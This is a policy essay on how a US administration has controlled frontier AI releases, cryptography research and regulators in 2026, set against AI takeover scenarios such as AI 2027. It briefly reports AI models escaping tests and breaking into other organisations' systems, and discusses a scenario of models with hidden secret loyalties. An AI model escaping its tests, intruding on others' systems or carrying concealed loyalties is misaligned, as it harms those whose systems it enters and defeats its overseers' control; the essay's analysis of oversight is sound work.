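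Courts can restrain a president only if someone sues over an order, and in this case OpenAI accepted a request. The usual account of how courts restrain a president misses this limit. An article in Just Security, for example, argued that judges would immediately block any attempt to impose a permit system without plausible backing in statute.

The framework was due on 1 August. The administration reportedly finished it early that month and declined to publish it. In early November, The Information reported that officials were still refusing to release information about it. Several senators had written to ask for details.

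Conner points out that under secret rules, an administration could treat the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner with early access to a new model before an election, and leave out the Democrats. His example is hypothetical, and there is no evidence that anyone has tried it. The Oversight Committee in *AI 2027* faces almost the same decision, and its members give both parties equal access partly because they fear exposure. Under the real framework, outsiders would find it harder to expose favouritism because they don't know what the rules require.

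### Subpoenas and cryptography

In mid-October the Federal Trade Commission, whose members the president can now dismiss at will, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported that the commission was investigating possible consumer protection violations and had sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

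AI models had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' systems, which was an obvious reason to investigate. But a commission that wanted to punish a company the president disliked could send the same subpoenas, so the subpoenas alone are weak evidence of either motive. If the commission pursued Anthropic but dropped similar cases against companies on better terms with the White House, that would be stronger evidence that it wanted to punish Anthropic.

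The latest intervention concerns cryptography, the mathematics that protects banking, messages and most other private internet traffic. The New York Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop cryptography research and to confine any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency (summarised in Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*).

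In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said that researchers testing unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography, had promptly told the government and had restricted access to the findings (Anthropic, 2026). The companies announced no pause, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, describe the statement as part of a joint effort with the administration to calm people after a week of conflicting warnings unsettled markets.

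The companies may have privately accepted a pause while still arguing against one in public. *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Reuters report of 6 December that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused at the NSA's request, Anthropic since October. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported the same day that it was unclear whether all three had paused. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources, but they agree that the NSA asked for a pause.

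VandeHei also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models without announcing it, and compares this to "a secret regulatory regime". If he is right, the government's control extends beyond its public disputes with Anthropic.

According to Reuters, the NSA is considering whether to require security clearances for sensitive code-breaking research in the AI industry and a first look at any significant findings. Clearances would give the government influence over who works on a project and what the company releases. Judges have rarely second-guessed the refusal of a clearance since the Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that these decisions belong to the executive.

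### Stopping a release and running a company

Congress passed no new law to authorise any of these actions. The actions differ in how the government applied pressure and how quickly that pressure worked.

| Event | How the government acted | How fast | Closest parallel in the scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon designation | Punished a company that refused its terms | Litigation lasted for months | The lawsuits that *AI 2027* mentions but leaves out of its plot |
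| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Issued an order, which Anthropic obeyed under protest | Hours | The president who acts alone in *Big AI* |
| GPT-5.6 | Made a request, which OpenAI accepted reluctantly | Before the planned launch | Aschenbrenner's more or less voluntary cooperation |
| Trade commission subpoenas | Compelled companies to supply information | Months, with no outcome yet | The subpoenas in *AI 2027*, though those come from Congress |
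| Cryptography | Made a secret request, which companies reportedly accepted | Weeks | The close, secret dealings between the White House and OpenBrain |

The administration has found a way to control AI companies without an appropriation from Congress. It can let private investors pay for the research and intervene when a model is ready, which costs the government much less than the project Aschenbrenner expected Congress to fund.

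However, the events mostly show that a president can stop or delay AI, which is easier than directing it as the Oversight Committee does in *AI 2027*. The nearest attempt at directing it in 2026 was the Pentagon's demand to use Claude for all lawful purposes, which Anthropic refused. A president who wants a model trained to obey the White House needs engineers to build it and a company willing to employ them, and can't get either by granting or withholding export licences.

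Control over releases would also do little to prevent the plot in Kastner's story, because the chief executive uses the strongest AI privately long before the public sees it. The June 2026 order took Fable 5 away from customers and Anthropic's foreign staff, but the company's American staff could have kept using it. Kastner's story also assumes that nobody outside the company is examining its unreleased models in 2027, but government testers were already examining such models in 2026. The NSA's benchmark measures hacking ability, so it would not reveal a secret loyalty. But an agency that already has access to the models could add a test for secret loyalties more easily than an agency starting from nothing.

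Anthropic complied within hours on 12 June, and OpenAI never refused. Nobody knows what an administration would do if a company with a much more powerful model ignored a Commerce letter or moved its work abroad. The government could prosecute, but the armed forces might by then depend on the work of a company with a large technical lead.

### Ordinary regulation or unchecked control

Governments routinely stop companies from selling dangerous products, and the United States has restricted exports of encryption tools for decades. Regulating a model that helps people break into computers is reasonable. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases if it follows a fair and transparent process set by statute. The delays were also short, at nineteen days for Fable 5 and about twelve for GPT-5.6. Even Conner, who calls the system a de facto licence, accepts that the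 June order may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that the executive order is the start of a workable system, because regulators need a way to measure when a model has become dangerous. The cryptography request is probably the strongest example for this side, because the companies confirm that they found real weaknesses, and keeping those weaknesses secret doesn't benefit any plausible political favourite.

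Critics object more to how the administration uses the power than to the power itself. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the June decision arbitrary because officials followed no formal testing process and had no agreed threshold for what was too dangerous. The administration was also already in a separate dispute with the company, Anthropic. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, and a judge later found that his department had retaliated against Anthropic in that dispute. The criticism extends beyond the left. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), whose author worked in the Trump White House, describes the voluntary programme as "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime".

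The administration held back OpenAI's GPT-5.6 two weeks later, which it would have had no reason to do if it had only wanted to hurt Anthropic. This makes a vendetta less convincing as the whole explanation and a general policy of control more convincing. But OpenAI received a request before its launch, whereas Anthropic received an order after its launch that cut off customers around the world. Without published criteria, nobody can tell whether the difference was due to the models or to the companies' relationships with the administration.

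I think there is a good regulatory case for some kind of power to block releases, but a poor one for this version, which keeps the criteria secret. Secrecy would greatly help a president acting in bad faith, because rivals and voters could not tell a safety decision from a favour. A president acting in good faith would lose little by publishing everything except technical details that would help attackers.

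Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* for replacing emergency orders and closed-door pressure with proportionate remedies. The Atlantic Council's more specific proposals would require the executive to write a finding of broad, continuing harm before suspending a model that the public already uses, and to send the finding to the relevant committees of Congress within 48 hours. A suspension order would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence.

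Under those rules, the committees would have seen the evidence against Fable 5 by about 14 June, and the company could have appealed. The order might still have lasted all nineteen days, which is well within the limit. The rules would not have covered GPT-5.6, which the public was not yet using, or the cryptography research, where the government apparently issued no order. Congress would have to require officials to also disclose informal requests to cover those cases, and a president who prefers to make such requests privately could veto the bill.

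## Whether an AI oversight body can stay independent of the president

Somebody has to apply any rule about when a president may or must stop an AI model. Scenario writers usually assign this to a committee or an agency, such as the Oversight Committee in *AI 2027* or the council in Hadshar's Project Fortress. They describe its members and sometimes its rules, but they rarely say who could dismiss a member over a vote. Since June 2026, the president has usually had that power under American law.

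### What independence consists of

Suppose a president wants an AI project to continue, and the body that oversees it has found a good reason to stop. Five things affect who gets their way:

- Appointment: a president who chooses every member may never need to overrule them. Senate confirmation and seats reserved for the other party both narrow the choice.
- Protection from removal: members can vote against the president and keep their jobs if the law allows dismissal only for "cause", such as neglect of duty.
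- Budget: a body with its own income, like the Federal Reserve, is hard to starve. Most agencies depend on money that Congress votes each year and the executive helps to distribute.
- Access to information: the body needs to see models and test results without asking permission from the people it oversees, and to publish what it finds.
- Power to halt: without this, the body can only advise.

A body can have some of these and lack others. The power to halt does little if the president can replace the people who hold it, and members who can't be dismissed are still no obstacle if they never see the test results.

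### The law on dismissing regulators

For ninety years Congress could protect the heads of some agencies from dismissal. The law that created the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) gave its five commissioners seven-year terms and let the president remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 President Trump fired its two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without alleging any of these. He told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, and in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) six of the nine Supreme Court justices held that the protection was unconstitutional.

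Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one person, the president, who needs other officers to help carry out the laws. He argued that those officers answer to the president only if the president can remove them, and he found support in a debate of 1789, when the First Congress set up the first departments. The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues in federal court, and Roberts classed all three as executive powers. By his test, any agency that carries out a law against private parties is exercising executive power.

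The ruling formally covers only the FTC. But the Congressional Research Service counts dozens of agencies with similar protections and thinks the president can now probably fire their members without cause. DLA Piper (2026) reports that the dissenting justices named several of these agencies, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. That commission can refuse to license a reactor, which makes it an obvious model for licensing AI.

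The Court made one exception, in the case of Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook. It upheld, 5–4, the law that lets a president remove governors only for cause, because the Federal Reserve follows in the tradition of the First and Second Banks of the United States, which the founding generation kept outside the president's control. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), a governor must also get notice of the charges and a chance to answer them, perhaps only in writing.

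The exception is narrow and not entirely secure. The majority declined to define "cause", so, as Semafor's *Supreme Court punts on future Fed firings* points out, Trump could try again on other grounds. In a dissent quoted by Talking Points Memo, Justice Amy Coney Barrett saw a contradiction between the two rulings, asking, "How can history support both a categorical rule and a carveout?" A new AI regulator could hardly justify a similar exception by citing a predecessor from the 1790s.

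The Court left two gaps that might matter more for AI. First, Roberts accepted that some offices hold no executive power, and cited an earlier case about powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which only help Congress legislate. Second, he did not rule on "inferior officers", the lower-ranking officials whom Congress can let department heads appoint. In *Morrison v. Olson* (1988), the Court had let Congress protect from removal a prosecutor of this rank who investigated senior members of the executive branch. The Congressional Research Service treats such officers' status as an open question. *A President Unbound*, an essay in the California Law Review, argues that the Court has in effect overruled *Morrison* too.

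Designing an AI regulator therefore involves a trade-off between its power over companies and its independence from the president. If the regulator could order a company to stop training a model, it would clearly be exercising executive power, and the president could dismiss its members at will. If it could only test models and report to Congress, its members might keep their protection from dismissal, but someone else would have to act on its findings.

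### Oversight bodies since 2025

The FTC usually has three commissioners from the president's party and two from the other, according to the BBC's *US Supreme Court ruling lets Trump fire top official on FTC*. The March 2025 firings left only Republicans. A minority commissioner cannot stop an investigation but can publish a dissent. A dissent would have been valuable when the commission subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, because outsiders had little else to judge its motives by. The ABA Journal describes the firings as part of a broader campaign to remove perceived liberals from independent agencies and replace them with loyalists. Members of at least eight agencies went to court over their removal.

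The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board would be a natural body to examine AI surveillance. Congress created it after the September 11 attacks to check whether counterterrorism programmes respect people's rights. In January 2025 Trump dismissed its three Democratic members. That left one member on a five-seat board that needs three for a quorum, so it could no longer act as a board. In May a federal judge ruled that two of the dismissals were unlawful, but an appeals court let the dismissals stand while the government appealed.

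The board can investigate and advise but cannot issue orders, so it may fall into the first of the gaps that Roberts left. However, its founding law does not require the president to have a reason for removing members. Congress could try adding such a requirement, which would be a good test of how much protection from removal the Court will still allow.

The administration dismissed Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Copyright Office, in May 2025, a day after her office released a report that doubted some of the legal arguments AI companies make for training on copyrighted work. She sued, and the Supreme Court let her keep serving while the case continues, though it said this was not a ruling on the merits.

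CAISI, the government's model-testing centre, has never been legally independent. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which belongs to the Commerce Department. In 2025, the Trump administration renamed the centre, then called the AI Safety Institute, and gave it a new emphasis on innovation.

The centre has had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, lasted four days. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that the administration pushed him out over his ties to Anthropic, which was then fighting the Pentagon in court. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) relays the Commerce Department's account that it simply chose someone else while Burns was still completing the paperwork. Both accounts could be true. His successor, Chris Fall,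 resigned in July after about three months, and *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head.

By autumn the centre was moving closer to the president. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would go to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to co-manage the centre.

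*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News in November, cited two former officials who said the White House arrangement was informal. The centre still had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its test results, and members of Congress had been asking why since August. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. It has been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

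None of this proves that anyone has altered a finding. A White House official spoke of problems with coordination, and an office that shares its work with intelligence agencies may well need to coordinate more. But once publication stops, outsiders can't evaluate a change in who receives the results first.

A "Super Intelligence Force" now sits above the centre. Trump announced it on 4 October, shortly after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026) adds that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent will be members. Trump can dismiss Clayton and Bessent at any time. He can't dismiss Vance, but few people would expect a vice president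 to oversee a president. The committee in *AI 2027* at least included company executives, who had their own reasons to resist the White House.

### An illustration with ten members

The numbers in this example are invented. A committee of ten oversees an AI project and needs six votes to slow it down. If each member independently votes to slow it with probability 0.6, the motion passes 63 per cent of the time.

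If three members always vote against slowing on the president's orders, the motion needs six of the other seven votes. It then passes only 16 per cent of the time, even though most members are as independent as before.

The table extends the example to other numbers of obedient members. It also shows what happens under the opposite rule, where the project slows down unless six members vote to let it continue.

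| Members who vote to continue on the president's orders | Chance of slowing when slowing needs six votes | Chance of slowing when continuing needs six votes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 83% |
| 1 | 48% | 73% |
| 2 | 32% | 59% |
| 3 | 16% | 42% |
| 4 | 5% | 23% |
| 5 | 0% | 8% |

Under the first rule, a president needs to control only five of the ten members to block any slowdown. Under the second, there is still a small chance of a slowdown when the president controls five. If three members obey the president, changing the rule makes more difference than freeing one of them from the president's orders.

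A bloc can dominate the committee even when nobody tells it to oppose slowing. Suppose five members are officials who always vote together because they work for the same president, and the bloc favours slowing with probability 0.6. The other five decide independently, as before. The motion, which again needs six votes, passes 59 per cent of the time, almost as often as it did with ten independent members. But it can't pass without the bloc, and with the bloc it needs only one more vote, which it gets 99 per cent of the time, so the bloc almost always decides the outcome.

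Anyone who knew only how often the committee slowed projects would miss this, because they could barely distinguish a rate of 59 per cent from one of 63 per cent. To see it, they would have to look at the cases in which the president cared about the result.

The president may not need to dismiss members or give them orders to influence the vote. If fear of dismissal makes members slightly more cautious, so that each favours slowing with probability 0.5 instead of 0.6, the motion passes 38 per cent of the time.

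Real members would read the same evidence and argue with one another, so their votes would be somewhat correlated for good reasons, and the exact percentages shouldn't be taken seriously. But the example shows that readers learn little from a committee's size alone. In *AI 2027*, the vote to slow down is 6–4, so a president who could turn one member would change the ending. The committee later has between five and ten officials, but that range means little until readers know whether the President can dismiss them.

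### Who should control the regulator

The argument for presidential control is mainly about elections, since voters cannot remove an expert board. Roberts wrote that when power is exercised badly, the people should know whom to blame "and whom to fire". He also argued that "independent" agencies are independent only of the president and tend to become more obedient to Congress, citing a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, who later became a justice and joined the dissent in *Slaughter*. An AI board would also face pressure from the companies it regulated, which would be among the richest in the world and have a strong incentive to win over its members.

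The argument also rests on speed, because a committee that has to meet, deliberate and vote is poorly suited to stopping a model that is already hacking into hospitals. The president can act within hours, as the Commerce Department did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Being close to the president may also help a small office. The Associated Press notes that some people expect the testing centre to gain prominence, and perhaps money, from moving closer to the White House.

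Those who favour insulation point out that the president is one of the people an AI regulator may have to restrain. Elections hold a president accountable only if voters can find out what happened and still act on it. A president who controls the testers can keep an embarrassing result from the public until after the election, and a president in a second term can't run again. Critics of the new arrangement at the testing centre told the Associated Press they feared that officials might alter or mute its findings to suit the AI industry. In that case, presidential control would have made it easier for the industry to capture the regulator.

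Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the majority, and the dissenters suggested that Congress might never have given agencies such wide powers if it had known that presidents would control them. The agencies still have those powers, and Gorsuch added that Congress would probably need a veto-proof majority to take them back, since few presidents would sign such a bill. Legislators who create an AI regulator now should therefore assume that every future president will control the powers they give it.

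The two sides are largely talking about different powers. Speed and electoral accountability are good reasons to let a president stop a dangerous model quickly. They are much weaker reasons to let a president decide which test results the public sees, because results rarely need to be published within hours and voters need them to hold anyone accountable. A sensible division would give the executive the power to stop models in an emergency and assign testing to a body whose findings the president can't suppress. *Slaughter* seems to permit roughly this division.

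### Designs for an AI regulator

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on 2 June 2026, proposes turning CAISI into a permanent institution with its own statute and funding. Its director would report to the Commerce Secretary or another senior Cabinet official. Once the centre had enough expertise, developers would have to submit their most capable models for evaluation before public release. The centre could recommend changes but could not approve or block a release. Developers would publish the findings and explain how they had responded.

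OpenAI calls for independent oversight, but it proposes no fixed term for the centre's director and no protection from dismissal, and it wants the White House to coordinate the centre's staff and resources. The centre would therefore depend on the president for appointment and removal about as much as it does now. The duty to publish is the best safeguard in the plan because it falls on the companies, so a president who silenced the director would still have to silence the companies.

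However, the plan lets a developer release a model without penalty if the centre lacks the people or hardware to finish evaluating it by a deadline. This protects companies from a slow bureaucracy, or from a president who wants to block a disfavoured company's model by delaying its tests indefinitely. But a president could also get a favoured company's model released untested by keeping the centre short of staff, which would be easy with a budget of $10 million a year.

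The lack of a power to block is convenient for OpenAI, which would be one of the regulated companies, but it also has a constitutional advantage that OpenAI does not mention. Congress might still be able to limit the president's power to dismiss an official who only tests and advises, so it could set a fixed term and require cause for dismissal, with some hope that the courts would uphold both.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* makes nearly the opposite choice. It describes a government project to build AI as capable as humans. A board of technical experts would have authority from Congress to approve or reject major decisions, such as training a new model. Managers would have to show that the project was safe before each new stage. Technical staff as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause, and employees who disagreed with a decision could have someone argue their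 case anonymously. Urgent warnings would travel through a channel modelled on one that American intelligence agencies set up in 1959. In its first year, that earlier channel cut the time for critical news to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

This design dates from September 2025, nine months before *Slaughter*. A board that commands a government project would almost certainly exercise executive power, so the president could now dismiss its members. The pause that staff can trigger seems harder for a president to prevent, since he or she would have to find and replace many engineers instead of a few board members, and might not learn of the pause until it had begun.

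Congress could strengthen such a board without protecting its members from dismissal. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require a quorum, or a supermajority that includes a member of the minority party. These rules need care because they make it harder for a watchdog to act. The quorum rule disabled the privacy board once Trump had dismissed enough of its members. But if a project needs the board's approval to continue, the same rule works against a president who empties the board, because the project must stop until the Senate confirms replacements. The president could order the engineers to continue anyway, and someone would then have to go to court to stop them.

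Other designs move oversight out of the executive branch. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, called in July 2026 for an independent industry body modelled on FINRA, according to the Ukrainian technology site InternetUA. FINRA is the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers and can fine or expel them. The president does not appoint its board, but the Securities and Exchange Commission approves its rules, and the president can now probably dismiss the commission's members. An AI version would also depend on the companies it policed.

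AI safety claims now rest on tests that companies run themselves or buy from firms they have chosen. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a clearinghouse to accredit and fund independent testers. Spreading the work among many testers would also make it harder for a president to suppress a result, as long as the president did not control the office that funded them.

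Congress could also put a testing office inside its own auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The president cannot dismiss the GAO's head, who serves a fifteen-year term. But the Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that the GAO's head may not exercise executive power, because only Congress can remove them, so the testing office could not halt a model. The office would also depend on agencies and companies to hand over what it needed, which agencies refused to do when the GAO audited DOGE.

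| Design | Who could dismiss its leaders | Could it stop a model? | How a president might weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's plan for CAISI | The president, through the Cabinet | No | Understaff it so that it misses deadlines |
| Expert board for a government project | Probably the president | Yes | Replace members until the votes change |
| Industry body like FINRA | Its own board | Yes, if the law made companies join | Put pressure on the agency that supervises it |
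| Testing office under Congress | Congress | No | Tell agencies to withhold documents |

Existing state regulators are probably the best protected from a president. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI safety, and no president can dismiss a state's attorney general. OpenAI praises these laws as the basis for a federal one, but it wants Congress to override state laws that cover the same risks once a federal framework is in place. A single national standard would be simpler for companies to follow, but it would replace several enforcers outside the president's control with a federal body whose director reports to the Cabinet.

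## Whether scenario authors still take American democracy for granted

Political scientists have lowered their ratings of American democracy because of several recent events, including the ruling that let presidents dismiss regulators. In November 2026, the president's party lost both houses of Congress. Scenarios written during the same two years vary in their assumptions about American politics, but there is much less evidence that political events caused the variation.

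### How far the ratings have fallen

V-Dem, a research project based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, reports the steepest fall. Its Liberal Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1 and covers elections, limits on the executive and individual liberties. Typically, five or more specialists on a country independently answer each underlying question. The United States fell from 0.75 for 2024 to 0.57 for 2025, when it ranked 51st of 179 countries. The next-largest decline that year was about a third as big. Only 36 of V-Dem's 25,464 yearly scores since 1789 show a larger one-year drop. The 2025 score is uncertain, with a likely range of 0.51 to 0.62, but even the top of that range is far below the 2024 score.

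The experts mainly lowered their ratings for constraints on the executive, the rule of law and free expression. Ratings fell sharply for congressional investigation of executive misconduct and for oversight by other bodies. V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) calls this the fastest "executive aggrandizement" in modern history, using Bermeo's term for what happened in Turkey. Elections contributed almost nothing to the decline because V-Dem scores them only in election years, so its 2025 figures still reflect the 2024 vote.

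*Freedom in the World Report 2026* (2026), from the Washington nonprofit Freedom House, represents a consensus among the analysts who research each country and the advisers and regional specialists who vet their conclusions. It gives the United States 81 points out of 100 for 2025, down from 84, and still rates the country "Free". The score was 93 in 2005, so three-quarters of the decline since then came before President Trump's second term.

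Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists, surveys others in the field several times a year. In its *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026), 568 of them rated American democracy at 60 out of 100 on average in July, down from 67 in November 2024 but up from a low of 53 in April 2025. These experts recently gave similar scores to Mexico (60) and Poland (63), and a much higher one to Canada (88).

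Pew Research Center sets the V-Dem and Freedom House scores beside a third index, from the Economist Intelligence Unit, which hardly moved.

| Rating | 2024 | Latest | Fall as a share of the whole scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem, Liberal Democracy Index | 0.75 | 0.57 (2025) | 18% |
| Bright Line Watch, expert survey | 67 | 60 (July 2026) | 7% |
| Freedom House | 84 | 81 (2025) | 3% |
| Economist Intelligence Unit | 7.85 | 7.65 (2025) | 2% |

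The four measures all show a decline but differ widely on its size. Some of the gap probably comes from what each one counts. V-Dem's index gives a lot of weight to limits on the executive, where most of the American changes have been. Quoting only V-Dem makes the decline look about six times as large as quoting only Freedom House.

All four ratings also predate the midterms. The first issue of Freedom House's *US Democracy Tracker* (2026), which covers July to mid-October, does too. It puts government accountability and media freedom in its worst category, "serious concern", and rates elections as "under pressure".

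### Whether the experts are too gloomy

These ratings depend heavily on judgment, and critics think the raters may have changed more than the countries they rate. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng looked for facts on which any well-informed observer would agree, such as whether ruling parties lose elections. In their worldwide data, which run to 2021, ruling parties had kept losing at much the same rate since the late 1990s, leaders were not evading term limits more often, and constitutional limits on executives had, if anything, grown slightly. Little and Meng concluded in 2024 that expert bias probably explained at least part of the worldwide decline in V-Dem's scores.

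V-Dem's statistical model corrects for an expert who rates more harshly than colleagues, but it assumes that each expert's standards stay the same over time. If years of alarming headlines make all of them stricter, the resulting bias could make the model show a decline that never took place.

Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025), in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, tested whether gloom about the world colours experts' judgments about their own country. They surveyed 334 of V-Dem's own experts, 88 per cent of whom believed that democracy had declined worldwide. They asked roughly half the experts about the world before their own country, and the others in the opposite order. On a scale from 0 to 1, where higher means more improvement, the first group gave its own country an average of 0.31 and the second 0.35, a gap that could easily be chance. The same prompt did make experts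 significantly gloomier about the restaurants in their country, at 0.63 against 0.71.

Marquardt and colleagues take the restaurant result as a sign that experts keep democracy separate from their general mood, but it also shows that mood can affect other judgments. Their margin of error for democracy is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one on restaurants, so the experiment does not rule out a modest bias. The scores the experts had actually given are better evidence, because they tracked the experts' views of the particular country more closely than their views of the world.

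Neither study settles the American case. Little and Meng wrote about world averages, and they accept that individual countries such as Hungary and Venezuela have backslid. A slow drift in standards could hardly have cut the American score by 0.18 in one year while most other countries' scores stayed where they were. A sudden, shared dislike of one president could have done so, but nobody has tested for that.

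Some of the American changes can be confirmed without expert judgment, though. The president dismissed commissioners whom a statute protected, the privacy board lost its quorum, and the Supreme Court overruled a precedent from 1935. The legal limits on an American president are looser than they were in 2024, even for someone who distrusts every democracy index. The country faced a test in November on Little and Meng's favourite measure, which is whether the people in power lose elections and accept the result.

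### What the midterms showed

Republicans lost the House and the Senate in the 2026 midterms. The political scientist Frances Lee had predicted in September that the vote would follow the usual midterm pattern, and in Sides and Lee (2026), *What the midterm showed about American democracy*, she says she should have been more optimistic. Turnout was the second-highest for a midterm in more than a century, and Republicans lost about as many seats as a president's party usually does when the president's approval is below 40 per cent.

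Federal and state governments had made real attempts to tilt the vote. CIVICUS's *USA* (2026), which the civil society alliance published the day before the election, reports that the federal government had gathered voter data, run error-filled citizenship checks, tried to restrict postal voting and withdrawn support for election security. Armed agents had questioned voters, and local election officials had received threats. Several states had redrawn their congressional districts to favour one party, some of them after the Supreme Court narrowed the Voting Rights Act.

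The redrawing partly backfired. To win extra seats, a party has to spread its voters more thinly across more districts, so it can lose many of those districts at once if there is a strong swing against it. North Carolina's Republican legislators designed a map to give their party 11 of the state's 14 seats, but as of 9 November, Democrats looked likely to hold ten.

Jonathan Bernstein, quoted in Political Wire's *A Big Win for Democracy* (2026), credits the states and the courts, including some Republican officials and judges, with beating back Trump's interference. The midterms are therefore evidence that federalism and the courts worked, as well as elections. Trump said he was "absolutely willing" to accept the results. Losing candidates had conceded by the time Lee spoke, except in a few very close races that were still open. Van Green's *Broad Satisfaction With 2026 Midterm Election Administration*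 (2026) reports that nearly all Democratic voters and 81 per cent of Republican voters were confident that officials had counted their own vote accurately.

Commentators drew different lessons from the midterms. The Center for American Progress (2026), in *The Midterm Election Strengthened Democracy and Showed the Limits of Subversion Tactics*, argues that the results improved the chances of a fair vote in 2028. Okafor (2026), in *What the Midterms Taught Us About the State of America’s Democracy*, argues that democracy "remains in the red" despite the results. Grossman (2026), in *Massive Midterm Rebuke, Still More Democratic Backsliding*, welcomes the shift in power but still expects the backsliding to get worse.

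They can disagree because one election is little evidence about the other checks. Presidents can still dismiss members of most independent agencies. From January 2027 the new majorities can hold hearings, issue subpoenas and deny funding, but the president can veto their bills and agencies can withhold documents. V-Dem's score for congressional investigations may well recover in 2027. If it does, that will mostly be because a different party is running the investigations, and the check will be as weak as before the next time one party controls the presidency and both chambers.

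The election was also a fairly easy test, because the president was unpopular, the margin was wide, and the presidency was not on the ballot. A White House that accepts losing Congress might not accept losing the presidency in a close race, and it would find supporters ready to believe claims of fraud. In Bright Line Watch's July survey, only 25 per cent of Republicans thought American elections were free of pervasive fraud or manipulation, half the share in February 2025.

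### Forecasts for 2028 and after

Bright Line Watch's experts expect a great deal to depend on the next president. They predict a rating of 72 in 2032 if a Democrat wins in 2028, 67 if the winner is a Republican whom Trump has not endorsed, and 49 if it is one whom he has. They also gave probabilities for four kinds of political system in 2032:

- Free and fair elections with strong checks on those in power: 24 per cent.
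- Free and fair elections with only moderate checks: 41 per cent.
- Unfair elections with weak checks: 27 per cent.
- No real chance of voting leaders out, and no real checks: 8 per cent.

The two worst outcomes together come to 35 per cent. Bright Line Watch warns that its experts have usually been too pessimistic, and in some forecasts it lowers their estimates to account for this.

The prediction site Metaculus' *U.S. Democracy Threat Index* (2025) covers narrower questions, averaging forecasters' probabilities for 39 events, such as a federal court holding part of the executive branch in contempt. By August 2026, 11 of the 37 events still being counted for 2025 and 2026 had happened. For 2027 and 2028, the forecasters gave a 75 per cent chance of a contempt finding and a 45 per cent chance of an official directing law enforcement not to enforce a court order. Bright Line Watch's adjusted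 expert forecasts and three AI forecasting systems put the chance of the second event between 11 and 24 per cent. The events that would come closest to ending the constitutional order, such as a suspension of habeas corpus, which lets prisoners challenge their detention in court, were given probabilities between 4 and 11 per cent.

The midterms have already made at least one of these forecasts out of date. In August, the forecasters thought Congress was slightly more likely than not to pass new voting restrictions in 2027 or 2028. That now looks very unlikely because Democrats control both houses.

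*Prediction markets & many experts think authoritarian capture of the US looks distinctly possible* (2025) reports that in October 2025, Metaculus users gave a 25 per cent chance that the United States would not be a democracy by 2030, but only a 3 per cent chance that Trump would be in power beyond 2028. The two forecasts are consistent if most of the danger comes from changes to the presidency itself, regardless of who holds it.

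At least one prominent scenario writer, Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, does not treat American democracy as safe by default, whatever his scenarios assume. In *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he notes that the index's value for 2027 and 2028 peaked at 47 per cent late in 2025 and then fell to 39 per cent, or about 15 of the index's 39 events. He finds it reassuring that forecasters expected no further decline during Trump's term. He gives little weight to the figures for earlier years, because the index's designers chose the questions in 2025 and may have picked the dangers that were on their minds.

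### Fifteen texts in order

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control of their governments without a coup or any other plot. Like Hadshar, they expect voting to continue but to matter less once governments no longer need people as workers and taxpayers. People might try to use the state to protect their economic position, but the companies replacing them would be using their growing wealth to influence the state.

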